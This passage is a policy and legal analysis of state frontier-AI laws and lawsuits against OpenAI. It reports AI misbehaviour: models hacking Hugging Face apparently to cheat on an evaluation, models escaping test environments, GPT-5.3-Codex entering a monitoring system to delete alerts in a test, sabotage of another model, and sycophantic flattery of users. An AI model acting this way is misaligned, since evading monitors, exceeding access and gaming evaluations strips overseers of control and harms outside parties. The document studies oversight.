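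SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only the few employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. An engineer who builds products and notices that nobody is monitoring a dangerous test may not qualify. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report violations of SB 53, but it may not help someone who reports a serious danger that breaks no law.

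Outsiders will learn little about individual employee or incident reports, because both are exempt from the state's public records law. From January 2027, the attorney general must publish an anonymized summary of employee reports each year, and the Office of Emergency Services must do the same for incidents. The attorney general's summary should at least show whether employees are using the channel.

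### Why the Hugging Face hack did not count

California said the July 2026 hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The statute recognizes four kinds of critical safety incident, and its wording explains most of that conclusion:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights (the numerical parameters that determine its outputs), or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury. The hack was an attack on another company's platform, and it caused no known injury.
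- Harm results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk." The models' conduct fits part of the definition of catastrophic risk, which includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control. But the hack came nowhere near the law's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI did lose control, in the ordinary sense of the words. Without an injury, the loss of control does not count, however much data or property is at stake.
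- A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Behavior in a test designed to elicit such deception is exempt.

The deception clause is the hardest to rule out, because it does not require an injury. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports that the models exploited a security vulnerability, apparently to look for information that would let them cheat on an internal evaluation. Cheating on a test arguably deceives the people who set it. But exploiting a software flaw, like breaking a window to enter a house, may not deceive anyone. The exemption for tests applies only if OpenAI designed the evaluation to bring out deception, and an evaluation of hacking skill would not obviously qualify.

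So a state lawyer could have made a respectable argument that OpenAI had to report the hack. That argument might well have failed, and a warning system should not depend on whether it succeeds. Under SB 53 the developer is the first to decide whether an event qualifies, and its lawyers can find a reason in almost every phrase of the deception clause to say that it does not.

OpenAI disclosed the hack voluntarily. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days, and none of these events triggered the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). The article cites a Politico report that the OpenAI incident fell outside the state's enforcement rules as well as its disclosure rules. That may be too broad, because the duty to follow a safety framework applies whether or not a critical safety incident has occurred. If OpenAI had promised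 particular containment measures in its framework and its staff did not apply them, the attorney general could seek a penalty. The case would depend on how specific the promise was.

### The case for a wider definition

Pho recounts that Newsom vetoed Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, and then signed the narrower SB 53. After the hack, Wiener called it a mistake to have settled for the narrower law. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that SB 53 itself became weaker after lobbying by technology companies.

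Wiener has an interest in defending his original bill, but OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, made a similar point in August 2026. It asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development. Constantin describes OpenAI as the first major AI laboratory to call for changes to the law.

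OpenAI's motives may have been mixed. Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes the company as saying its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research," and one technology executive told him that smaller competitors might struggle to absorb such costs. A rule can improve safety and also benefit the company that proposes it, so its wording matters more than the motive behind it. OpenAI would define a serious incident as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. This would cover the Hugging Face hack, but it might not cover a model that disables monitoring inside the company or copies itself to a hidden server. Either behavior would worry people who fear loss of control.

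One reasonable argument for a high reporting threshold is that developers deliberately try to make models misbehave in tests, so an agency that received every result could miss the important ones. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, treats how to sort incident reports as one of the main choices California faces in implementing SB 53. It argues that the law is meant to generate evidence while AI is changing too fast for detailed rules, and that California must ensure "sufficient information on serious incidents is reported to the government."

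By that measure, the definition is too narrow. A law meant to produce early evidence should cover near misses, because they show what might go wrong before many people die. Aviation authorities, for example, ask airlines about dangerous failures even when there was no crash. Excluding behavior that researchers deliberately provoke would remove many of the less useful reports, while a real attack on another company's systems would still be reportable.

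### New York moves the reports to a financial regulator

The original version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act would have given the state's attorney general more power. Developers would have had to publish a redacted safety protocol, and the attorney general could have read the unredacted version, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The maximum penalties would have been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

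Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. She objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity," according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026 she signed amendments that brought the act close to SB 53. They cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million and adopted California's revenue threshold, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

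A new office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers, will run the system. Developers must report critical safety incidents to it within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Under the New York State Senate's text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the office "shall consider" sending incident reports and risk summaries to the attorney general. This is a slightly firmer link than California's, but the office can still decline to send them. The amended act requires no independent audit and has no whistleblower section.

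The attorney general thus lost direct access to safety protocols, and the maximum penalty fell by 90%. In return, New York gains a specialist office that developers must fund. The office can fine a developer $1,000 a day for failing to file a disclosure statement, which identifies the company, its owners and its contacts. It can also write rules, and the act expressly allows it to consider additional reporting requirements. New York might therefore be able to obtain reports of escapes like the July one without new legislation. Whether this helps the attorney general will depend on how well the two offices cooperate.

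### Illinois gives the attorney general reports and audits

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on July 6, 2026, about two weeks before OpenAI disclosed the hack. It is the only one of the three laws that requires developers to send incident reports to the attorney general. The act requires developers to report to both the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency within 72 hours of learning facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. Both offices must review the reports.

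The act is also the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). From January 2028, a large developer must hire an outside auditor each year to check whether it has complied with the act's framework and transparency requirements. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the findings. The auditor may see unredacted documents, but the company can forbid copying or require the auditor to read them on the company's premises.

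The auditor must describe any material deviation from the requirements and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send one to the attorney general. This could do much to solve the problem of the missing complainant, because an auditor should notice a skipped safety test, and the attorney general would then have a written account of it before anyone is harmed.

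The audit measures compliance with a framework that the developer wrote, so a company can pass by following a weak one. The act gives the attorney general access to the report on request, but "with redactions," which may remove the details that an investigator needs most. A subpoena might obtain the redacted material.

The Illinois attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, and the money goes into one of the attorney general's project funds. These sums are modest compared with the cost of preparing a case against a leading AI company. The penalties may be useful mainly because they rise for repeat offenders.

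| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| When do the duties start? | January 2026 | January 2027 | Disclosure statements in January 2027, frameworks and audits in January 2028 |
| Who receives incident reports? | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| How long does a developer have to report? | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
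| Does the attorney general see the reports? | Only if the agency shares them | Only if the office shares them | Yes |
| What is the maximum penalty? | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Must an independent auditor check compliance? | No | No | Yes, every year |
| Does the act protect whistleblowers? | Yes | No | Yes |

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as oversight through transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Levi and colleagues see the laws as an emerging patchwork, but the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* says they look like a coordinated set, in which New York adds an oversight office to California's transparency rules and Illinois adds audits. The texts mostly support the second view, since long passages match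 almost word for word. This should help attorneys general work together, because a failure to follow a safety framework that violates one state's law may well violate another's.

New York and Illinois also repeat California's mistake by using SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident, so a similar hack in 2028 would probably not be reportable under any of the three laws. Illinois's attorney general will receive incident reports directly, but may get very few unless the definition changes.

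### California's proposals of November 2026

On November 18, 2026, Newsom published recommendations to change SB 53 so that the state, rather than each company, would set baseline safety standards (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Companies would have to undergo independent testing while they train, develop and deploy models. The state would also expand incident reporting and could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. To prepare, companies would need verified plans for containing their models and shutting them down.

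Newsom also wants the state to have the power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors that then do the same. Some safety researchers expect humans to lose control of AI through this process, and a cap would let the state act before an accident. The cap would be difficult to write because AI already helps with ordinary programming at these companies, and a regulator would need to measure when that help had become a self-sustaining cycle.

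The proposals followed an executive order in which Newsom convened outside experts, including the AI governance scholars Gillian Hadfield and Alondra Nelson. Newsom's announcement cites dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited vulnerabilities on outside platforms. He has also ordered agencies to speed up work on two laws he recently signed. SB 813 creates a framework for independent organizations that assess the safety of AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence. California may therefore have auditors before it has a law requiring frontier developers to hire them.

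Baseline standards would make an attorney general's case much simpler, because the office could compare a developer's conduct with a rule that applies to everyone, however vague the company's own framework is. Setting these standards would require technical judgments that few state lawyers can make, which is a good reason for a specialist agency to set them and the attorney general to enforce them in court. The recommendations assign the new powers to "the state" and leave open how to divide them among its offices. A shutdown order would probably have to come from an agency that can act within hours, since even an urgent lawsuit takes longer.

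None of these recommendations binds a developer yet. Newsom's final term ends in January 2027, so the next governor and the legislature will decide whether to adopt them.

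## The first alleged breach of SB 53: GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 came in February 2026, within six weeks of the law taking effect. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, said OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards its own framework required. OpenAI disputed this. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, described the case as a possible precedent for the new law.

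This case comes closer than the others to isolating an attorney general's interest in catastrophic risk. The complaint was that OpenAI had skipped a precaution it had promised in writing. Nobody had been harmed, no customer had lost money, and OpenAI was not waiting for the state to approve a deal. SB 53 fits such a complaint well because, as Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) notes, the law focuses on transparency and risk management and creates no new liability for harm caused by AI.

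### What OpenAI had promised

The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is OpenAI's plan for models that could cause severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI assesses whether a model reaches a "High" or "Critical" level in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model is High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets.

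GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. The company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached this level but could not rule it out, according to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model on February 5. The model passed the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's hacking tests. It completed 80% of the attack scenarios in simulated networks, compared with 53% for its predecessor.

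At the High level, the framework calls for security controls, safeguards against misuse by customers, and safeguards against misalignment, which here means a model escaping human control and causing severe harm on its own. The misalignment safeguards apply to "large-scale internal deployment," meaning use by OpenAI's own staff. A model skilled at hacking might disable the company's monitoring or break out of the isolated environment it runs in. OpenAI warned in the framework that this could undermine its ability to track and reduce every other risk.

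The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put the misalignment safeguards in place. The best evidence for this comes from OpenAI. It had been monitoring its internal use of such models for five months, but the monitoring was asynchronous, so it did not check each action before the model took it. OpenAI acknowledged that this did not prevent harm in a way "that would be adequate for a Safeguards Report," the document in which it explains why its safeguards are sufficient.

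### OpenAI's defense

OpenAI told Nolan it was confident it had complied with SB 53. It said the misalignment safeguards apply only when a model has both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy. OpenAI defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out a long sequence of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction, tricking people where necessary.

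OpenAI had anticipated the objection in the system card, where it said it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous and promised to make its intended meaning more explicit in future versions. Nathan Calvin, general counsel at Encode, replied that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me." The Midas Project argued that even if the wording was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before releasing the model.

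### Two readings of the same table

The disputed rule is in a table that describes the risks of a High model in one column and lists the safeguards in the next. The words "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" appear in the risk column but not in the safeguards column.

OpenAI's reading makes sense if the two columns are read together. The framework requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce "the associated risk," and OpenAI says the risk of a model bypassing its controls arises in combination with long-range autonomy. On this view, a model that cannot act for long without human direction does not pose that risk and needs no safeguards against it. The safeguards column is also headed "guidelines," which sounds less strict than a rule.

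The Midas Project's reading follows the wording of the safeguard. The entry begins with "Require" and contains no condition about autonomy. OpenAI could have added one, since it did limit the safeguard to large-scale internal deployment. At least one outside reader understood the rule this way long before the dispute. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from April 2025, lists misalignment safeguards among the consequences of a High cyber rating, although it adds the word "probably."

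An appendix to the framework gives the Midas Project a better argument. In it, OpenAI lists five claims it could establish to show that it has guarded against a misaligned model, including that the model lacks the ability to act autonomously. If only autonomous models needed the safeguards, this claim would be useless for a High cyber model, since any model that needed them would fail it. OpenAI could answer that the appendix is labeled illustrative in the framework, but the claim makes much more sense if every High cyber model needs safeguards and a proven lack of autonomy is one way to meet the requirement.

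The two sides therefore disagree mostly about what OpenAI had to prove. The Midas Project says OpenAI needed good evidence that the model could not act autonomously before staff used it on a large scale, while OpenAI says it needed the safeguards only if it concluded that the model could act autonomously. This difference matters when the tests are poor, and OpenAI admitted that it had no robust tests of long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. When it was uncertain about the model's hacking skill, OpenAI had done the opposite and assumed the higher level because it could not rule that level out.

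### How autonomous was the model?

OpenAI's test results leave this question open. In one simulated attack, GPT-5.3-Codex set off too many alarms to finish the task. It then found a key in a log, used it to enter the monitoring system, and deleted the alerts. OpenAI wrote that the model's performance across the scenarios suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy." Testers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model keep making progress on difficult cyber tasks over tens of hours of analysis.

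Other results support OpenAI's conclusion. The security company Irregular gave the model multi-stage attacks with realistic constraints, and the model solved none of them. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found low rates of covert deceptive behavior. But Apollo also found that the model was very good at sabotaging another AI model when told to do so. OpenAI's defense relied mainly on what the model could not do, and Apollo warned that such gains may reduce confidence in safety arguments of this kind.

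The company may well have been right about GPT-5.3-Codex, since its definition of long-range autonomy is demanding. But it had a strong commercial reason to reach that conclusion. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's safety policy, said an earlier version of the policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities." *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher's account of the dispute from the Midas Project's side, says Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under this pressure.

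### What a court might decide

A judge would have few precedents for a document that a company writes for itself and a statute then makes binding. One guide is contract law, where judges often interpret an ambiguous term against the party that drafted it, and OpenAI drafted the framework alone. But SB 53 imposes penalties, and judges usually want a rule to be clear before they punish anyone for breaking it. This concern carries less weight when the company wrote the rule and could have changed it at any time by publishing a new version with its reasons.

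A judge would probably give little weight to an explanation that OpenAI first published on the day of the release. Otherwise any developer could escape its framework by claiming the wording was ambiguous whenever a safeguard became inconvenient. Earlier evidence of what the company meant would be much more useful. The attorney general could subpoena the records of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that recommends safeguards, and ask when the company "realized" that its wording was ambiguous. OpenAI's defense would be strong if staff had always treated autonomy as a condition, but it would look like an excuse if someone had pointed out the missing safeguards before the release and managers had gone ahead anyway.

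The state would also have to prove that OpenAI had deployed the model internally on a large scale, a term the framework leaves undefined, and that the Preparedness Framework was the document SB 53 required OpenAI to follow in February. Nolan describes the framework's commitments as legally binding, and in the reply she reports, OpenAI disputed what the framework meant, not whether it applied.

The Midas Project has the better reading of the text, but a court might not adopt it. The penalty would also be at most $1 million per violation, which is small for a company that Gallagher says was valued at $730 billion. A ruling on how to interpret frameworks would matter more than the penalty. If judges interpreted ambiguous wording against the developer, companies would have a reason to write clearer commitments, although some might make fewer of them.

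### The attorney general's response

A representative of Attorney General Rob Bonta's office told Nolan that the office was "committed to enforcing the laws of our state," including new ones on AI safety and transparency. The office would not confirm or deny any investigation, which is normal practice, so outsiders cannot tell whether the complaint led to one. Bonta's staff could also have raised the complaint at one of their regular meetings with OpenAI's executives under the restructuring agreement, but neither side publishes what they discuss.

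Dropping the complaint would not prove that the office is indifferent to catastrophic risk. Its lawyers might have preferred to wait for a clearer breach, because losing the first SB 53 case over an ambiguous table could weaken the law. But developers have less reason to treat their frameworks as binding if an attorney general does not enforce even the law's limited requirements. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, said SB 53 requires companies to do little more than "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

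### A new framework without the disputed rule

On May 28, 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and designated it as its framework under SB 53. The document also covers European rules. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and includes practices that go beyond current legal requirements. The Preparedness Framework still carried its April 2025 date in September, so OpenAI had not promptly added the promised clarification.

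The new document describes its second level of cyber risk in almost the same words as the old High level, but it does not require misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment. OpenAI instead promises "appropriate" measures and says it will not deploy a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels. The new framework is broader in one respect, because it treats loss of control as a separate category of risk, though OpenAI calls most of the levels in that category exploratory.

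The change would make a similar complaint harder to bring today. The duty to follow a framework most clearly covers the document the company has designated, which no longer contains the disputed rule. An attorney general might still use SB 53's ban on misleading statements if OpenAI claimed to follow the Preparedness Framework and did not. That case would be less direct, and OpenAI could defend its statement as reasonable and made in good faith.

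After the July 2026 hack of Hugging Face, Calvin and Johnston told Fortune (2026) that the models involved seemed to have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. The highest cyber level in the new framework has the same description but doesn't trigger an automatic halt. So even if Calvin and Johnston were right, the attorney general might not have been able to enforce the halt through SB 53.

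Anthropic had already done something similar. According to Gallagher, it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework just before SB 53 took effect and kept its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary commitment. The compliance document defines levels of risk but does not tie binding safeguards to them. Companies can have good reasons for keeping two documents, since a research plan may need to change faster than a legal one and may use different definitions. But keeping them separate makes the most specific promises the hardest for an attorney general to enforce.

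California could narrow this gap by specifying how much detail a framework must contain. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* counts this among the early decisions that will shape how the state manages AI risk for years. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* recommended that OpenAI assess the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use and make its framework's thresholds measurable and externally enforceable.

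OpenAI's practice has improved since February, whatever its legal duties. OpenAI says it monitors the reasoning of a later model, Astra, during training and testing as well as in later use, and that its monitors trigger a security response that can interrupt high-risk activity. This addresses the weakness it had admitted in its monitoring of GPT-5.3-Codex. The hack is a more likely reason for the change than the Midas Project's complaint, because the hack showed what models could do inside OpenAI's own testing systems.

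### Other complaints and the position in December 2026

In February 2026, the Midas Project raised a second possible breach, this time by Google. The company had promised new safety evaluations whenever an update materially increased a model's performance. On February 12, it released a version of its Deep Think reasoning mode that scored 84.6% on a difficult reasoning test. Google said the mode ran on Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 31.1% on the same test. Gallagher reports that Google first pointed to its existing evaluations and later said it had conducted additional ones. A week after the release, Google introduced Gemini 3.1 Pro, which led the Midas Project to suspect that Deep Think had been using an entirely new model. An investigator could settle that question with a few internal records, so the Google case might be simpler than a dispute over wording.

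The group has also accused xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, of releasing a coding model in August 2025 that exceeded the company's own limit for dishonest answers. SB 53 was not yet in force, so the attorney general could not enforce it against that release.

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 involves a different part of the law, its whistleblower protections. A claim would depend on whether the researchers held jobs that the law covers, whom they told about their concerns, and whether their reports contributed to the dismissals. The researchers could bring the claim without waiting for Bonta.

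Bonta's November 2026 suit against OpenAI relies on broader state laws, and he has sought stronger rules. In December, he and State Senator Josh Becker introduced a bill that would require independent verification of monthly safety reports from the largest AI laboratories, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). This would give the state an outside check on a developer's account of its own safeguards in a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex.

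## The chatbot lawsuits: whether action for children and consumers reaches frontier safety

Attorneys general have taken no public action over GPT-5.3-Codex, but they have been active on chatbots. Since August 2025, dozens have signed letters to AI companies, two have set up a task force with OpenAI and Microsoft, and nine states have sued OpenAI over harm to children and deception of consumers. This work could also help with catastrophic risk if the resulting evidence, rulings and court orders apply to how companies test and control their most capable models.

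### Letters, a task force and an inquiry

In August 2025, 44 attorneys general from both parties wrote to 12 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, about chatbots that had sexual conversations with children. Internal Meta documents showed that the company had let its AI assistants flirt with children as young as eight, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Demands Companies End Predatory AI Interactions with Kids* (2025).

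A second bipartisan letter followed in December, about delusional outputs, in which a chatbot reinforces a user's false beliefs. The signatories cited numerous incidents, particularly among vulnerable people, and demanded more quality control and other safeguards, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Continues Fight to Protect Children* (2025). Quality control could also serve frontier safety, because a company that lets outsiders check a model for delusional answers before release could also let them check whether it helps with weapons. But the tests would be quite different, and a company can ignore a letter.

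North Carolina Attorney General Jeff Jackson and Utah Attorney General Derek Brown tried cooperation instead. In November 2025 they announced a task force with AI developers, including OpenAI and Microsoft, to work on technical safeguards, especially for children. The members would also create a "standing forum" to coordinate their work, according to Regulatory Oversight, a law firm's blog. The firm told its business readers that the task force let them engage with states early in an AI system's development.

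Early contact would help frontier safety, because an attorney general who hears about a model before its release can ask what it can do. The task force could also teach state lawyers how developers test their models. But the companies take part voluntarily and choose what to disclose, so the task force is unlikely to reveal anything they would rather hide. Within a year, nine other states had sued OpenAI.

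California was more forceful with xAI. In January 2026 Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation of the company after people used its chatbot, Grok, to make sexualized images of women and children without their consent. The victims were real people and the images were public, so his office could see the harm without a subpoena. A month later, his office would not say whether it was investigating the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, so OpenAI did not face the pressure that a public announcement puts on a company.

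### Florida's ten counts

On June 1, 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Attorney General James Uthmeier's suit names Sam Altman and five OpenAI entities, including the nonprofit foundation. Much of the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) describes what happened to people who used ChatGPT. A Texas teenager died after ChatGPT told him he could safely combine kratom, an herbal supplement, with the anti-anxiety drug Xanax. ChatGPT spent weeks persuading another user, Allan Brooks, that he had broken modern cryptography. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, examined Brooks's chat logs and found that ChatGPT had agreed with him in 86% of their exchanges and flattered him in 91%.

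Most of the ten counts require an injury or concern the treatment of customers, but three might also cover a danger that has not yet hurt anyone.

| Count | Claim | Could it cover a danger that has hurt nobody yet? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unfair or immoral business practices | Perhaps, because the law covers unethical practices that offend public policy |
| 2 | Unconscionable business practices | Unlikely, because the claim concerns the terms customers must accept |
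| 3 | Deceptive business practices | Yes, if a false safety claim is likely to mislead customers to their detriment |
| 4 | Collecting data from children under 13 without parental consent | No |
| 5 and 6 | Negligence and gross negligence | No, because the state must show damage |
| 7 and 8 | Defective design and failure to warn | No, because the state must show damage |
| 9 | Fraudulent misrepresentation, against OpenAI only | No, because customers must have relied on the claim and suffered for it |
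| 10 | Public nuisance | Perhaps, because a court can stop a continuing threat to the public |

The counts that require an injury could still affect how companies prepare for larger risks. Count 5 alleges that OpenAI had a duty to test ChatGPT adequately and didn't. If a court agreed, other developers would have a financial reason to test their models before release, and their safety staff could cite the ruling when a manager wanted to skip a test. Count 7 asks the court to treat ChatGPT as a product, so that OpenAI would be liable for a defective design even if it had taken reasonable care. Either ruling would influence companies through the threat of damages, which is weakest for a disaster too large for any company to pay for.

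In count 4, Florida uses federal privacy rules to define an unfair practice under state law, without suing under the federal statute. A state with no frontier AI law might try to do the same with the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk in California's SB 53, although a judge could well refuse to apply another state's rules.

### Broken safety promises as deception

Several pages of the complaint are about frontier safety. Florida alleges that Altman promised 20% of OpenAI's computing power to a "superalignment team" to work on preventing AI from betraying humanity. The team got only 1% to 2%, and one of its researchers said most of that was on the company's oldest machines with the worst chips. OpenAI later dissolved the team. Its leader, Jan Leike, had told the board that safety came third at the company, behind revenue and behind making models more capable.

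Florida also accuses Altman of getting around safety reviews. In December 2022 he allegedly assured the board that a safety panel had approved many features of GPT-4, some of which it had not approved. In 2023 he allegedly told OpenAI's president that, on legal advice, a new model did not need a safety review. The company's general counsel said he was confused about where Altman got that impression. Florida says OpenAI moved up the launch of GPT-4o in 2024 to beat Google by a day. It also says the company evaluated the model for one week instead of the months it needed, and that Altman overruled safety staff who asked for more time.

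Count 3 bases a legal claim on part of this story. Among other deceptive acts, Florida alleges that OpenAI told the public it tests ChatGPT properly for safety while "actively undermining safety in the pursuit of profit." An attorney general could make the same claim against any developer that advertises its safety testing and then cuts the tests short.

The pledge of computing power is not on that list, but Florida incorporates it into every count as a background fact, so a judge could consider it. Florida would still have to show that the pledge was likely to mislead reasonable consumers to their detriment, and hardly anyone chooses a chatbot based on how its maker allocates computing power. Altman's alleged lies to the board pose a similar problem, since directors are not consumers. Delaware and California could probably pursue them more easily through their supervision of charities, because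 the board was running a nonprofit.

The GPT-4o allegations are stronger because they connect a rushed safety review to people who were harmed. Adam Raine, the California student whose death came up in the restructuring review, used GPT-4o, as did Brooks and several others named in the complaint. OpenAI could reply that its preparedness team looks for catastrophic dangers such as help with biological weapons, so even months of its tests might not have caught a model that encouraged suicidal teenagers. Florida partly answers this by alleging that staff wanted more time to test how the model could harm users.

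Florida took much of this material from published journalism, above all a *New Yorker* investigation of April 2026, so the complaint contained little new information. The lawsuit could reveal much more if it reaches discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents. Florida could then request records of how much computing power the superalignment team received and who decided to shorten the GPT-4o tests. Those records would show how OpenAI makes safety decisions when it is in a hurry, which matters as much for loss of control as for bad advice to teenagers. However, the records might stay confidential, and the case could settle before discovery.

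In count 7, Florida also uses OpenAI's warnings about AI against the company. It argues that Altman and OpenAI knew ChatGPT could cause harm including, "according to them," the extinction of humanity, and released it anyway. This is a weak argument about a chatbot's design, since Florida does not explain how ChatGPT itself would cause extinction. Executives may also talk less openly about catastrophic risk if attorneys general quote them in lawsuits. The failure-to-warn claim in count 8 creates the opposite incentive, because it penalizes a company for keeping quiet about known dangers.

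### The claim against Sam Altman

Nine of the ten counts name Altman as well as the company. Uthmeier wants to hold him personally liable for what the complaint calls his "utter disregard for the risk to human life." Florida alleges that Altman personally chose which ChatGPT features went into production, controlled or approved the unlawful conduct, and benefited from it.

The chief executive's possible personal liability may be the most useful part of the case for frontier safety. A company worth more than $850 billion, as Florida values OpenAI, can pay many fines without changing how it operates. A chief executive who might have to pay damages himself has more reason to listen when safety staff ask for another month. The effect would be smaller if the company or an insurer covered his losses.

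Florida still has to prove the claim. Altman lives in California, so he could argue that a Florida court has no jurisdiction over him. If he lost that argument, the state would have to connect his own decisions to harm in Florida, and a general reputation for dishonesty would not be enough. The evidence that he overruled staff on GPT-4o therefore matters much more than the complaint's long account of his earlier career.

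### What Florida asked the court to order

Florida's requested orders are much narrower than its accusations. The state wants the court to stop OpenAI from collecting data from children under 13 without notice and verifiable parental consent, and from misrepresenting ChatGPT's risks or failing to warn about them. It also seeks damages, including punitive damages, and up to $10,000 for each willful violation of the consumer statute.

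OpenAI could satisfy Florida's specific requests with parental consent forms, clearer warnings and more careful advertising. Florida did not ask the court to make OpenAI rebuild its safety team, give that team more computing power, or let outsiders check its tests. Florida also asks the court more generally to end all the unfair practices it lists, including offering a dangerous product "without adequate safety testing." A judge could base a testing requirement on that phrase, but Florida did not propose what adequate testing would involve.

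The potential penalties are large. Florida says ChatGPT has millions of users in the state. If a court counted one willful violation for each of a million users, the maximum penalty would be $10 billion, compared with $1 million for a violation of SB 53, California's frontier AI law. A judge might count far fewer violations, but this uncertainty still gives an attorney general more bargaining power under an ordinary consumer law than under SB 53.

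Uthmeier's September request for a halt to new models went well beyond the complaint. The Hugging Face hack had happened between the two. Having already sued over chatbots gave him a practical advantage, because he could make the request in a case that was already before a judge.

### Eight more states sue

On October 14, 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the attorneys general coordinated the suits, used the same counsel and filed complaints with long identical passages. All the attorneys general except Arizona's are Republicans. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) contrasts this with the 2023 litigation against Meta, which 42 attorneys general joined.

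Like Florida, the eight states rely on consumer protection law. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to imitate compassion, and that the chatbot gives dangerous medical advice and encourages some people to hurt themselves or others. Nebraska also relies on its Age-Appropriate Online Design Code Act, according to *OpenAI faces suits for harming kids in Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia* (Carolino, 2026).

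Unlike Florida's complaint, the October suits also cover the behavior of OpenAI's experimental models. The states accuse OpenAI of creating rogue models that broke into other companies' systems, deceived the people using them and changed their own instructions, according to the Associated Press's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). Idaho listed "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse" among the harms to the public. The states link the experimental models to ChatGPT by arguing that OpenAI misled people into believing that ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing.

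Two states asked for orders that address loss of control directly. They appear in Radar Digital's *Eight U.S. states sue OpenAI over ChatGPT risks* (2026):

- Idaho wants to stop OpenAI from deploying advanced models, or continuing to test them, outside secure environments, with independent verification. OpenAI would also have to report incidents in which an autonomous system exceeds its controls or gains access to resources without authorization.
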